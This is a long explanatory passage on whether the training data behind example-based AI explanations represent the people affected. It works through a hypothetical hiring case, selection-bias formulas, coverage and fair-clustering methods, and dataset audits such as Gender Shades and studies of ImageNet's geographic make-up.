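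Gini and Galvani came to doubt that "a generally representative sample" had any precise meaning. Neyman applied the word to the sampling method instead. He called a method representative if it lets the statistician calculate an interval for the unknown quantity from any possible sample, and if these intervals miss the true value no more often than a limit chosen in advance, whatever the population is like. Suppose the firm had drawn 100 people by lot from everyone with Nora's features and 60 of them had succeeded. The usual 95% interval for the success rate would run from about 50% to 70%. This particular interval may be wrong, but the procedure misses only about one time in 20. The firm would have that assurance because the people were drawn by lot, and could not get it by inspecting the 100 files.

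Zhao (2020), in *Sample representation in the social sciences*, objects that this standard gives little guidance to researchers who can't sample at random, and that even random samples can be unbalanced by chance. The sample for a large American survey of mental illness was drawn as randomly as was feasible, but it was 47.5% men, compared with 49.1% of the population. The researchers corrected for this by giving men's answers more weight (post-stratification). Researchers on a similar German survey adjusted for different characteristics, and those on an Australian one made no such adjustment. Zhao prefers to call a sample representative if it is balanced on all relevant features, however the researchers obtained it.

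The firm is in the situation that worries Zhao. Its files cover only people who applied, were hired and stayed long enough to be assessed. They are not a random sample, so Neyman's assurance does not apply, and their representativeness depends heavily on which features count as relevant. For a claim about one applicant, whether successes and failures were equally likely to end up in the files can matter more than features such as age, sex and education.

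### What the evidential claim needs

Consider everyone with Nora's features, and let p be the share who would succeed in the job. Suppose those who would succeed enter the records with probability a and those who would fail enter with probability b. Successes in the files then make up a fraction pa of the whole group, and failures make up (1 − p)b. The recorded share of successes is therefore

q = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b).

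If a = b, the two probabilities cancel and q = p. If they differ, q is wrong (unless everyone succeeds or everyone fails). The odds make this easier to see:

q / (1 − q) = [p / (1 − p)] × (a / b).

If there are files on a fraction a of successes and a fraction b of failures, the odds of success in the files are the true odds multiplied by a/b. Files on 1% of each therefore give the right answer on average, but files on 90% of one and 30% of the other do not.

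In Nora's case, p = 0.6. Suppose successful employees often leave for better jobs before their first review, so that a = 0.3, while those who struggle tend to stay, so that b = 0.9. The recorded share is then 0.18/(0.18 + 0.36), or one third, and the firm rejects her. It would reject her whenever a was at most two thirds of b. Even if every file is accurate, collecting ten times as many in the same way would only make the firm more confident in the wrong figure.

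The formula implies that matching each group's share of the applicants is neither necessary nor sufficient for the files to show its success rate correctly, which runs against ordinary talk about representative data. Suppose that half of 1,000 applicants had short stays in past jobs, like Nora, the other half had long stays, and 60% of each group would succeed. One firm's files include everyone with long stays but only 5% of those with short stays, regardless of how they performed. Nora's group makes up less than 5% of these files, yet its 25 files will on average show 15 successes, which is the correct 60%. In another firm, a = 0.3 and b = 0.9 for both groups. Its files contain 270 people from each group, matching the even split among applicants, but show a success rate of only one third for both.

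So a comparison between Nora and people like her can be accurate even if the sample has the wrong demographic proportions, but selecting files by outcome makes it inaccurate however well the proportions match. Twenty-five files are still a weaker basis than 500 because chance has more effect on a small count, but adding more files of the same kind would fix that.

Neyman anticipated part of this result. He generally opposed deliberately choosing which people to sample, but he accepted it for studying how one quantity, y, depends on another, x, where choosing people with widely varying values of x makes the estimate more precise. He thought such cases "rather exceptional", but they are normal in machine learning, where a model's task is to predict an outcome from features.

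The result assumes, however, that the firm compares Nora only with people who have the same chance of success. Suppose too few files match hers exactly, so the firm widens the search to include a second kind of applicant, of whom only 30% succeed. If Nora's kind makes up 80% of this wider group among applicants, the group's success rate is 54% and the firm hires her. But if selection that ignored outcomes has reduced her kind to half of the group in the files, the success rate there is 45% and the firm rejects her. A similar problem can arise with a model that fits one simple pattern to everybody, because the pattern will suit the largest groups best.

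It also assumes that selection doesn't depend on anything unrecorded that affects success. Suppose half of the people with Nora's features have a recommendation from a current employee, which the files omit. Of those with a recommendation, 80% would succeed, compared with 40% of the others. If the firm has hired 90% of the first group and 10% of the second, the success rate in its files is 76%, while the true rate is 60%. The managers hired without seeing any outcomes, but they selected on something that predicts success, so a and b differ.

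If the firm knew a and b, it could correct the count by weighting each success by 1/a and each failure by 1/b. In the first example, this turns 0.18 and 0.36 back into 0.6 and 0.4. But estimating a and b requires information about people who are not in the files.

Unlike local comparisons, prototypes depend directly on the dataset's proportions because they summarise the whole dataset. With 80 short-stay and 20 long-stay employees in the files, the program picks a short-stay prototype whatever the applicants are like. If four out of five applicants had long stays, a local comparison could still be valid despite the mismatch, but the program might present a long-stay employee as a criticism. Reweighting the files to match the applicants would fix this, and the firm could do it because it requires only the applicants' features.

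### The people a firm never hired

Even carefully kept hiring records lack performance data for rejected applicants, because a firm learns how people perform only if it hires them. Researchers call such records *selective labels*, because past decisions determined which cases have a recorded outcome.

Whether this harms the evidential claim depends on how managers made those decisions. If they used only features recorded in the files, hiring could not have favoured future successes over future failures among people with the same features, so a equals b. But managers who decided this way may have rejected everyone with Nora's features. The firm would then have no files on people like her and could only extrapolate from people with different features.

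Managers usually also interview applicants, and some are good at it, so their decisions draw on information that isn't in the files. Suppose they hire 75% of those who would succeed and 25% of those who would fail. Out of 100 applicants like Nora, they hire 45 future successes and ten future failures, so the success rate in the files is 82% rather than 60%. This doesn't hurt Nora, whom the firm would be right to hire anyway. But a group in which only 40% would succeed has a success rate of 67% in the files. A model trained on these records to replace the interviews would recommend the whole group, and most of them would fail. The better the managers were at choosing, the more their records overstate how many of the applicants would succeed.

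The same mechanism can hide discrimination. If managers demanded more of women than of men with the same CV, the women they hired would tend to be unusually good. The files would then show women doing better than men, but that comparison would leave out the able women the managers turned away.

Without further assumptions, the files give only a range for the success rate. If the firm hired 55 of 100 similar applicants and 45 of them succeeded, the 45 it didn't hire might all have failed or all have succeeded, so the success rate for the whole group is between 45% and 90%. The firm's threshold of 50% falls within that range, so it can't tell whether to hire such applicants. Hiring a few applicants at random would narrow the range but lead to some bad hires.

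Selective labels also make wrongful rejections harder to discover than wrongful hires. When the firm wrongly hires people from a group, their poor results enter its files and lower its estimate of the group, but when it wrongly rejects a group, it gets no new results that could correct the estimate. Example-based explanations have the same gap because they draw on the same files. The company can truthfully tell Nora that it has no record of a rejected applicant who would have done well, but it could not have one, because it only records the performance of people it hires.

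### When the past stops being a guide

Training data that once matched the applicants may no longer do so. Chasalow and Levy quote the statistician David Hand, who considers the standard assumption that future cases come from the same distribution as the training data "perhaps more often incorrect than correct".

In *covariate shift*, the mix of features changes but the chance of success for people with given features stays the same. If the firm starts to attract more applicants with short stays, prototypes go out of date, but a close comparison between Nora and people like her remains valid. In *label shift*, the proportions of successes and failures change but the mix of features within each outcome stays the same. Selection by outcome distorts files in this way if a and b are the same for everyone.

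The relationship between features and outcomes can change too. Perhaps short stays used to be a sign of trouble and are now ordinary. Suppose 80 of the firm's matching files date from a time when 40% of people like Nora succeeded, and 20 date from the present, when 60% do. On average, 32 + 12 = 44 of the 100 files will be successes, so the firm rejects Nora. Using only the recent files would give the right answer on average, but with only 20 files, the firm would still have about a 24% chance of rejecting her. How much of the past to discard depends on how fast things are changing, which the firm has to estimate from the same files.

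Past data can also be a bad reason for a decision even if they are accurate and remain so. Chasalow and Levy give an example from the historian Dan Bouk. In the 1880s, American life insurers charged Black applicants the same premiums as white applicants for two thirds of the benefit. They cited the 1870 census and other data, which showed higher mortality among African Americans, and argued that the difference would always exist. Slavery had ended only recently and discrimination continued, so higher mortality was to be expected.

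Activists won laws against this practice in several Northern states, beginning in 1884. They argued that mortality could change, because the Civil War had made the future different from the past that the figures covered. They also argued that equal treatment was a right, even if the difference in mortality persisted. In the terms used for Nora, the first argument is an objection to the evidential claim, and more representative data could have answered it. The second is that the claim would not justify the decision even if it were true, so such data could not have answered it.

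Chasalow and Levy add that the insurers' practice worked against change by reinforcing the inequalities behind the figures. Something similar could happen in hiring. If people with Nora's CV did badly because managers gave them the worst assignments, the files might be a good guide to how she would do under the same managers. Rejecting her for that reason would penalize her for the managers' conduct and let the firm overlook it.

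### Comparing the files with the applicants

A firm can check its files by comparing them with its recent applicants. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard list several measures for this. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, which give the share of each group at or below each value. The earth mover's distance is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other if both are pictured as piles of soil. The maximum mean discrepancy, which the prototype method uses to compare prototypes with a dataset, can also compare two datasets across many features at once.

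Suppose 80% of the people in the files stayed one year in their past jobs and 20% stayed five years, while applicants are split evenly between the two. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is 0.3. The earth mover's distance is 1.2 years, because 30% of the files would have to move by four years to match the applicants. With a similarity of 1 for people who stayed equally long and 0 otherwise, the squared maximum mean discrepancy is 0.18. These statistics measure how much the two groups differ, but not whether the difference matters for Nora.

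Babbar, Guo and Rudin (2025) argue in *What is Different Between These Datasets?* that such figures reveal too little about the nature of a change, and use examples to describe it instead. One of their methods, which can work without labels, compares the neighbourhoods of prototypes in two datasets. It can show, for example, that one dataset has fewer cases similar to a particular prototype. Another method finds the cases whose removal would make the same features equally important in both datasets. This method needs labels, so the firm could use it to compare old employees with recent ones, but not employees with applicants, whose performance nobody knows yet.

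Missing outcomes limit every comparison with applicants. In the firm where a = 0.3 and b = 0.9 for everyone, the mix of features in the files matches the applicants exactly, so all three distances would be zero. But the success rate in the files would still be one third instead of 60%.

Survey researchers face the same difficulty with people who don't answer. Schouten, Cobben and Bethlehem (2009), in *Indicators for the representativeness of survey response*, argue that the response rate alone is a poor guide to the resulting bias. They propose an indicator of how much the probability of responding varies between people,

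R = 1 − 2S,

where S is the standard deviation of those probabilities. R is 1 if everyone is equally likely to respond. Applied to the firm's records, with entry into the files in place of response, the true value for people like Nora is about 0.41, which signals a serious problem. But the firm can't observe who would have succeeded, so it has to estimate the probabilities from recorded features. On those features, everyone in the group has the same probability of 0.54, and the estimated R is a perfect 1.

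A firm may not know the target well enough to make these comparisons. Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, a white paper on using machine learning in aircraft, trains and cars, argue that nobody can show that a sample is representative if the population's distribution is unknown. They recommend first defining the conditions under which the system will operate, then planning how to sample from them and checking the plan's quality. They conclude that developers must restrict the model's use if the operating conditions are not fully known. For the firm, that would mean not using the model on kinds of applicants the firm has never hired.

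## When training data are inclusive

Training data are *inclusive*, or have good *coverage*, if they contain enough cases of every relevant kind of person, whatever the proportions. A firm may have hired people of every kind but very few of some. One case of a kind is enough for an existence claim, but an evidential claim usually needs more.

A perfect miniature can fail this test. Suppose people like Nora make up 1% of applicants and 60% of them would succeed. A miniature of 1,000 files contains ten people like her. Even if those ten were chosen at random, there is a 37% chance that five or fewer succeeded, in which case the firm rejects her. With 100 such files, the chance that half or fewer succeeded is under 3%. The firm could get 100 by collecting 10,000 files in the same proportions, or by seeking out more people like Nora, which would make the files a worse miniature. Survey researchers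 often seek out extra members of rare ethnic groups in this way.

The number of cases needed depends on how close the decision is. If 90% of people like Nora would succeed, the firm would get the wrong answer from ten files less than 0.2% of the time. The number also depends on how finely the firm divides people into kinds, since finer divisions leave fewer cases of each kind.

Coverage in this sense is measured by counting, which can miss how people are portrayed. *Diversity and Inclusion Metrics in Subset Selection* (Mitchell, Baker and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three properties of a set of search results. *Heterogeneity* is variety of any sort. *Diversity* is variety in characteristics tied to social power, such as gender and race, measured against a target distribution. *Inclusion* is how well the results represent a particular user, on a scale from −1 (the user finds them stereotypical)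 to 1 (a good match). In the paper's example, a set of images for "construction worker" includes several genders and skin colours, but the men are at work on modern building sites, while the women appear in nostalgic pictures, as toys or clip art, or as passive figures. The set is diverse but not inclusive of a woman who works in construction.

Personnel files can have the same defect. If half of them are about women but all the women were receptionists, the files cover both women and engineers but no women engineers. The firm can find this gap by counting combinations of characteristics, but it can't learn that way whether Nora would accept the comparison, which is part of what Mitchell and colleagues mean by inclusion.

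### The distance to the nearest case

Suppose the firm has 900 files on one group and 100 on another. Both groups are spread evenly over the same ten-year ranges of education and average tenure. To explain a decision, the firm shows the applicant the nearest file from their own group.

With d features, the expected number of files within distance r of a person is

n × c × rᵈ / V,

where n is the number of files in the group, V is the size of the region they occupy and c is a constant (π for two features). The nearest file lies roughly where this number reaches one, so the typical distance is proportional to n^(−1/d). The ratio between the two groups is therefore

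(900/100)^(1/d) = 9^(1/d).

With two features, the nearest case is on average about two months away for the larger group and six months away for the smaller one, a ratio of 3. With ten features the ratio falls to 1.25, but only because everyone's nearest case is now far away. Even in the larger group, the nearest case typically differs from the applicant by more than 40% of a feature's full range, compared with less than 2% with two features.

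The applicant can't tell any of this from the explanation. Some file is always nearest, so the company can always produce "the most similar past employee", and the wording is the same whether the gap is two months or six years. A vote among neighbours has the same weakness. To find 25 files, the firm has to look about 11 months in each direction for a member of the larger group and nearly three years for a member of the smaller one. If prospects change much over three years of tenure, the vote for someone in the smaller group mixes people who have little in common.

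The firm could instead search all 1,000 files together. The nearest case to a member of the smaller group would then be closer, but nine times out of ten it would come from the larger group. The comparison is sound only if education and tenure relate to success in the same way in both groups.

Researchers in case-based reasoning, the branch of AI that solves new problems by adapting old solutions, have studied coverage for decades as part of a case base's competence. Leake refers to a 1995 paper by Smyth and Keane on how to delete cases without reducing competence. Removing one of many near-identical files barely reduces coverage, but removing the only file in a sparse region leaves the applicants there without a usable comparison.

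One simple measure of this kind is the share of future applicants for whom the firm has a file within some tolerance. With a tolerance of six months, the firm's files cover 99.9% of the larger group and 54% of the smaller. If applicants come in the same nine-to-one proportion, overall coverage is about 95%, which hides the poor coverage of the smaller group. Lay readers may still suspect gaps, as Leake reports that some participants in the car insurance study thought the coverage of examples looked insufficient. Leake concludes that an explanation should address the competence of the system as well as the individual case.

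### Prototypes from every group

A summary of the files can leave out a small group even if the files themselves do not. Kleindessner, Awasthi and Morgenstern (2019), in *Fair k-Center Clustering for Data Summarization*, prevent this by fixing in advance how many prototypes come from each group. They start from the k-centre problem, which is to choose k cases C so as to minimise

max over s of d(s, C),

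where d(s, C) is the distance from case s to the nearest chosen one. This treats the worst-served person as the measure of a good summary, however few people resemble that person. A well-known shortcut starts with any case and repeatedly adds the one farthest from all those chosen so far. Its worst distance is never more than twice the best possible.

With two groups and fixed quotas, the program first runs this shortcut. If it has picked too many people from one group, it swaps some of them for members of the other group in the same cluster. If that isn't enough, it chooses again within the clusters that contain only the first group. The guarantee weakens to five times the best possible distance for two groups and 11 times for three, although Kleindessner and colleagues never saw a large factor in their experiments. Later variants allow more flexible quotas. *Approximation Algorithms for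 Fair Range Clustering* (Hotegni, Mahabadi and Vakilian, 2023) sets a minimum and a maximum for each group. *Fair Clustering for Data Summarization* (Gadekar, 2024) sets minimums for groups that may overlap, so one person can count as both a woman and someone over 50.

Someone still has to choose how many examples each group gets. Kleindessner and colleagues point out that if 70% of chief executives are men, a summary of ten pictures could include three women, to match reality, or five, to show that gender doesn't define the role. The summary with three women is a miniature of the population, while the one with five is closer to coverage.

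Quotas also change only which examples people see. Suppose two of the firm's 1,000 files are about people with foreign degrees, and a quota puts one of those files among ten prototypes. An applicant with a foreign degree could reasonably infer that the firm has plenty of experience with people like her, even though the model had almost no such cases to learn from.

### A census experiment

Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard tested how a model is affected by the choice between a training sample that is a miniature of the population and one selected for coverage. Using US Census Bureau survey data on 195,665 working Californians, they fitted linear regressions to predict the logarithm of income from nine features, including age, education, hours worked, sex and race. In each of five rounds, they set aside a fifth of the people for testing and drew samples of 31,306 from the rest.

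The miniature sample matched the rest on age, sex and race. The density sample favoured people far from their nearest neighbours, so it drew heavily on sparse regions. A third sample came from a determinantal point process, a probability distribution that gives higher probability to sets of people whose features differ.

| Training data | Mean squared error | Parity gap, White and Native American |
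|---|---|---|
| All 156,532 people | 0.7912 | 0.2286 |
| Miniature sample | 0.7915 | 0.2401 |
| Density sample | 0.8321 | 0.1637 |
| Determinantal sample | 0.7989 | 0.2144 |

Training on the miniature worked almost as well as training on five times as much data. Density sampling raised the error by about 5% and cut the parity gap by about a third. Native Americans were 0.9% of the Californians in the data, so a miniature contained roughly 280 of them.

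The parity gap compares the incomes that the model predicts for the two groups, not how accurate those predictions are. It could shrink because predictions for Native Americans got better or because they got worse. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard describe the outcome as less disparate accuracy, but the parity gap alone doesn't establish that. Their other fairness measure is more relevant because it measures whether predictions depend on group among people with the same actual income. It fell from 0.0017 with the miniature to 0.0010 with density sampling, though it was already small. Racial variety alone doesn't explain the smaller parity gap, because the determinantal sample was the most racially varied of the three but had a gap close to the miniature's.

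The clearest advantage of coverage appeared outside California. When Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard applied the Californian models to the other 49 states and Puerto Rico, the density model did better than the miniature in 41 of the 50 areas, and by an average of 4% across all 50. Models trained on Massachusetts also did better at home with a miniature and better elsewhere with coverage. A firm therefore has some reason to prefer a miniature if it expects its applicants to stay much the same, and to prefer coverage if it is about to recruit in new places.

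But sampling for coverage doesn't automatically help a small group. Density sampling finds the group's members only if they are in sparse regions of the data. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard cite an earlier experiment in which selecting diverse images did not improve the balance of men and women. This happens when pictures of men and women are too alike for the program to separate.

### How many cases each group needs

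Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, propose a formula for how the error for a group g depends on the data:

error for g ≈ σ² / n_gᵖ + τ² / n^q + δ,

where n_g is the number of cases from the group and n is the number from everyone. The first term shrinks only with the group's own data, the second shrinks with anybody's, and δ is error that more data cannot remove. The constants differ between tasks and may differ between groups.

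If the total is fixed and p and q are the same for all groups, the allocation with the lowest error for the whole population gives each group a share proportional to

(γσ²)^(1/(p + 1)),

where γ is the group's share of the population. With p = 1 and the same σ for everyone, a group that makes up 10% of the population should get 25% of the sample. The reason is diminishing returns, since an extra case teaches more about a group with few cases than about one with many. In units of σ²/n, the population's average for the first term is 0.1/α + 0.9/(1 − α) when the smaller group's share is α. That comes to 2.0 for a proportional sample, 1.6 at 25% and 2.0 again for an even split. Under these assumptions, a miniature isn't the best choice even for someone who cares only about average accuracy, but equal numbers are no better.

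Rolf and colleagues varied the mix of groups in five real datasets while keeping the total amount of training data constant. In one set of images, overall error rose sharply when animals made up less than 10% or more than 80% of the training data. Between such extremes, overall error changed little across the datasets, but the errors for individual groups could change considerably. This suggests that a developer can often greatly reduce the error for a small group with little increase in overall error. Giving extra weight to the small group's existing cases also helped in some tasks, though less than a better mix did.

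The formula is harder to use for planning. Rolf and colleagues simulated a pilot of 5,000 book reviews, fitted the formula's constants, and used them to choose the mix of genres for another 40,000. Across ten random pilots, the recommended share for one genre ranged from almost nothing to 82%.

### Explanations of unequal quality

Data from other groups can improve predictions for a small group (the second term in the formula), but they don't give the firm any more members of that group to cite as examples. One group could therefore get worse explanations than another even when decisions for both are equally accurate.

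Researchers have looked for such differences mainly in feature-based explanations. LIME, a popular method, uses a simple linear formula to approximate a complicated model for cases similar to one person's. Its *fidelity* is how closely the formula reproduces the model's predictions. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022) reports that fidelity differed between groups across a wide range of LIME's settings.

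Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*, simulated 20,000 people to find out what causes these differences. When they reduced the disadvantaged group's share of the training data to as little as 5%, the gap in fidelity reached at most 1.6 percentage points. When they instead removed everyone in that group below some value of a feature, the gap reached 4.5 points. It was largest, at 27.6 points, when the feature affected the outcome differently in the two groups. These results favour defining coverage by missing regions as well as low shares. Shares did matter in real income data, however. With logistic regression, raising the share of men, whose incomes were harder to predict, from 5% to 50% reduced the gap from 3.8 to 1.4 points in one version of the model and from 2.1 to 1.1 in another.

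Better training data will not remove every difference in explanation quality between groups. In *Gender Bias in Explainability*, Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025) tested six methods that score the importance of words, using five language models and three tasks. Two of the tasks used pairs of sentences that differed only in gendered words. All six methods could produce explanations of significantly different quality for male and female sentences, even when the models had been trained only on data balanced in this way. Dhaini and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to the explanation methods.

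*Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the quality of explanations written by language models also varies with the demographic group of the person concerned. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) traces differences in faithfulness to errors triggered by certain feature values, not by group membership itself. Those values are more common in some groups than in others.

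These studies did not test explanations that cite training cases, but the mechanism in the last study closely resembles the distance problem. A nearest-neighbour search applies the same rule to everyone but gives worse examples to people in sparse regions of the data. This creates a difference between groups if some groups fall in those regions more often than others.

### The limits of collecting more data

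Collecting more cases is often the right remedy for thin coverage, but the gain can be small. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) retrained the last layer of partly trained models on datasets of constant size, raising one group's share from 0 to 100%. For chest X-rays, accuracy on older patients was the same whether the new data contained none of them or only them. For skin images, by contrast, a model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if the new data included none from that source.

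The best predictor of how much balancing the data between two groups affected accuracy was the distance between the model's internal representations of those groups, among cases with the same label. If the representations overlap, one group's cases can stand in for the other's. In two large radiology models, balancing the data by gender or race had little effect, but balancing by imaging procedure or camera view raised accuracy by two or three percentage points.

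These results concern moving a fixed budget between groups, not adding to it, and the models had already been trained on some data before the retraining. Effects were up to ten times stronger when Alloula and colleagues let training change the whole model. They also warn that people could misuse their findings to justify not investing in data on marginalised groups. Explanations give a further reason for caution, because a model trained mostly on men's scans may diagnose women well, but the hospital will still have few women's scans to show a patient who asks for a comparable case.

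The typical distance to the nearest case also shrinks slowly as a dataset grows. Halving it takes four times as many cases with two features and 1,024 times as many with ten. A firm with detailed CVs may improve its examples more by recording fewer features, or only the relevant ones, than by adding cases from years of extra hiring.

Data collection can harm the people it is supposed to help. Rolf and colleagues note that targeting particular groups can subject them to undue surveillance or bypass their consent. They also note that more data are unlikely to help if the system measures the wrong thing.

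Privacy matters again when the company displays a case. Leake accepts it as a concern for case-based explanation and says it has received relatively little research. The risk is greater when the data include few people like Nora. If the firm has hired only two people with her background, she may be able to work out whose file she is seeing even without a name. Removing details would protect that person but also remove some of what Nora needs to judge whether the comparison is fair.

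## What studies of real datasets have found

Researchers can't check a real dataset against a complete record of the world, because nobody has one, and any such record would be another dataset with its own biases. They have therefore compared datasets with one another, or counted how many people from each group they include and measured how well models work for each group.

### Telling datasets apart

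In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) tested image collections with a game called Name That Dataset. If the collections were fair samples of the visual world, it should be hard to tell which one an image came from. They trained a simple classifier to name the source of an image, using 1,000 images from each of 12 collections. On new images, it was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing.

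Some differences between collections are harmless, since one might cover cities and another the countryside. But the classifier could also tell which of five collections a cropped picture of a car came from, with 61% accuracy against 20% for guessing. Side views were especially common in one collection, and racing cars in ImageNet.

They then trained programs to recognise cars using one collection and tested them on others. Average precision, which measures how well a program ranks images with cars above images without them, fell from 53.4% on the program's own collection to 27.5% on the others. Drops like this partly reflect differences in how hard the tests are. A program that had learned to find people from ImageNet scored higher on the other collections than on ImageNet, because two of them were easy. Comparing programs on the same test images removes this difference in difficulty. On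 ImageNet's car test, the program trained on ImageNet scored 57.4%, and those trained on other collections averaged 29.4%.

Torralba and Efros also point out that a collection's definition of a car depends partly on which images it includes as "not a car". When they tested car and person detectors against a mixture of negative images from six collections, performance fell by about 20% for three of the collections. Counterfactual examples have a similar weakness, because the search for the nearest person with a different outcome covers only people the firm has on file.

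Image collections have since grown to billions of images, and their makers have tried to make them more varied. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) repeated the game of guessing which collection an image came from, using three of these collections: YFCC (photographs from Flickr), CC (captioned images from the internet) and DataComp (captioned images from a large web crawl). A neural network trained on a million images from each identified the source of new images correctly 84.7% of the time, against 33.3% for guessing. With six collections, its accuracy was 69.2%. Twenty people with a machine learning background, who could browse labelled images for as long as they liked, averaged 45.4% on the three collections. As a control, Liu and He divided one collection at random into three parts, and the network could not tell which part new images came from.

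So the collections do differ, but the scores don't show how. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, argue that much of the difference the networks detect comes from image size. Original image sizes vary between collections, and resizing the images to a common format leaves traces that a network can detect. Saleknia and Sabokrou gave three trained networks 1,000 meaningless computer-generated textures, each 100 pixels wide, a size common in DataComp. The networks classified between 75% and 83% of the textures as DataComp images.

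Saleknia and Sabokrou used a program to sort real images into three groups by content, without giving it the source of any image. The groups matched the three collections only 47% of the time. Saleknia and Sabokrou conclude that earlier work greatly overstated the differences in content between collections.

That conclusion is probably too strong. Sorting by content finds the main ways in which images differ, but two collections can contain the same kinds of image in different proportions. When Saleknia and Sabokrou trained a simple classifier on the same content features, it identified the source correctly 67% of the time. In *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024) used a model to describe each image in one sentence, then trained a classifier on the descriptions alone. It was right 63.8% of the time. A one-sentence description is unlikely to carry much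 trace of how someone resized an image. They also found YFCC leans towards outdoor scenes with people, while DataComp has many digital graphics.

Nora's firm could run the same test by training a classifier to tell its files from recent applications. If the classifier failed, the recorded features would probably match well, though the firm would still know nothing about missing outcomes. If it succeeded, the reason might be trivial, for example that the old CVs are scans and the new ones are not. Such differences could also distort the search for similar cases. Saleknia and Sabokrou cite a study in which a program identified the source dataset of brain scans 71.5% of the time. If a hospital's program relies on the same signals, the scan it displays as "most similar" may come from a similar scanner rather than a similar patient.

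### Seven sources of harm

*A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) distinguishes seven faults that are all called "bias", according to where they arise in building and using a model. The examples in the right-hand column apply these categories to Nora's firm.

| Source | What goes wrong | In the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Historical | Accurate data reflect a world that produces harmful results | Women did badly because managers held them back |
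| Representation | The data under-represent some of the people the model will serve | Few files on people with foreign degrees |
| Measurement | A feature or label is a poor stand-in for what matters, or works worse for some groups | Reviews underrate some employees |
| Aggregation | One rule covers groups that need different ones | Short stays mean something else for contractors |
| Learning | Choices made in training widen differences between groups | A simplified model ignores rare careers |
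| Evaluation | The test data do not resemble the people the model will serve | The firm tests the model only on office staff |
| Deployment | People use the model for something it was not built to do | Managers use the hiring score to set pay |

Most audits of which people are missing from datasets concern representation or evaluation. The two are easy to confuse because a published count may describe the data used to test a model, while an explanation that cites training cases depends on the data used to train it.

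### Where the photographs come from

ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million labelled photographs, was for years the standard dataset for training image classifiers. Suresh and Guttag report that about 45% of its images came from the United States and most of the rest from elsewhere in North America or Western Europe. Only 2.1% came from India and 1% from China, although more than a third of the world's people live in those two countries.

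These figures describe only composition. Suresh and Guttag cite a 2017 experiment on performance by Shankar and colleagues, in which a classifier trained on ImageNet did significantly worse on some categories, such as "bridegroom", when the photographs came from countries like Pakistan or India.

India's 2.1% of ImageNet amounts to some 25,000 photographs, which would be only 25 per category if they were spread evenly across its roughly 1,000 categories. Suppose a classifier fails to recognise a Pakistani bridegroom and displays the closest training photographs, none of which shows a wedding. He might infer that men dressed like him are rarely bridegrooms, when in fact the collection has few pictures of weddings like his.

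Rebalancing such a collection afterwards is difficult. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard describe a project to balance the demographics of ImageNet's pictures of people. The project could adjust only one attribute at a time, because balancing race and gender together would have left too few images in the subcategories.

### Whose faces are in the benchmarks

In *Gender Shades*, the best-known audit of this kind, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) examined two datasets that researchers used to test face analysis programs, and classified people's skin on a six-point scale from dermatology. People with lighter skin made up 79.6% of IJB-A, which the US government had released as a geographically diverse benchmark, and 86.2% of Adience. Only 22 of the 500 people in IJB-A (4.4%) were women with darker skin.

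Buolamwini and Gebru then built a more balanced benchmark from official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three European countries. They used it to test three commercial programs that classify a person's sex from a photograph. The table gives the percentage of each group that the programs misclassified.

| Program | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
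|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

The study doesn't quite show that unrepresentative training data caused these error rates, though people often cite them as proof of its effects. IJB-A and Adience are test collections, and the companies did not say what they had trained their programs on. Darker-skinned women may well have been scarce in the training data too, but a shortage of darker faces in general would not explain why Face++ did so well on darker-skinned men. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that skin colour may go together with facial shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rarer in the training data.

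Poor photographs do not fully explain the errors either. The programs misclassified between 24% and 36% of darker-skinned women even on the South African photographs alone, which were comparable in resolution to the European ones and covered the widest range of skin types.

The study does clearly show how an unbalanced test can hide such failures. IBM's program misclassified 12.1% of the parliamentarians. If the groups had the same proportions as in IJB-A, and the error rate for each group stayed the same, the overall error rate would be about 5%.

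IJB-A would also be a bad source of examples. It contains 80 darker-skinned men and 22 darker-skinned women, so a program that retrieved faces largely by skin tone would show a darker-skinned woman mostly pictures of men. She could reasonably but wrongly infer that faces like hers usually belong to men.

The Algorithmic Justice League's *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades* describes a later audit by Buolamwini and Deborah Raji that found similar disparities in Amazon's software. Researchers building more recent benchmarks have tried to improve how they obtain pictures as well as whom the pictures show. In 2025 Sony AI released the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), with 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. The participants gave consent, were paid and described themselves, whereas Buolamwini and Gebru had to judge skin type and sex from photographs on parliamentary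 websites. Sony's researchers found that some models did worse on people who use "she/her" pronouns and traced this to the greater variety in those people's hairstyles, which a count of men and women would not reveal.

However, FHIBE is mainly a tool for testing. A company whose model passes such a test may still have few training images of some groups, and so few relevant examples to show people in those groups.

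### Which patients the models learn from

In medicine, much of the concern has been about geography. *Geographic Distribution of US Cohorts Used to Train Deep Learning Algorithms* (Kaushal, Altman and Langlotz, 2020) reviewed papers from 2015 to 2019 in six specialties, including radiology and dermatology. According to a summary by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, 71% of the US studies whose patients could be located used patients from California, Massachusetts or New York, and about 60% used patients from those states alone. These studies included no patients from 34 states.

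*Validation of a Deep Learning Tool in the Detection of Intracranial Hemorrhage* gives the number of such studies as only 56. With so few, some states would probably have been missing even if researchers had chosen locations at random, but chance is a much less plausible reason for the concentration in three states. The review counted where patients came from and did not measure whether the algorithms worked worse elsewhere.

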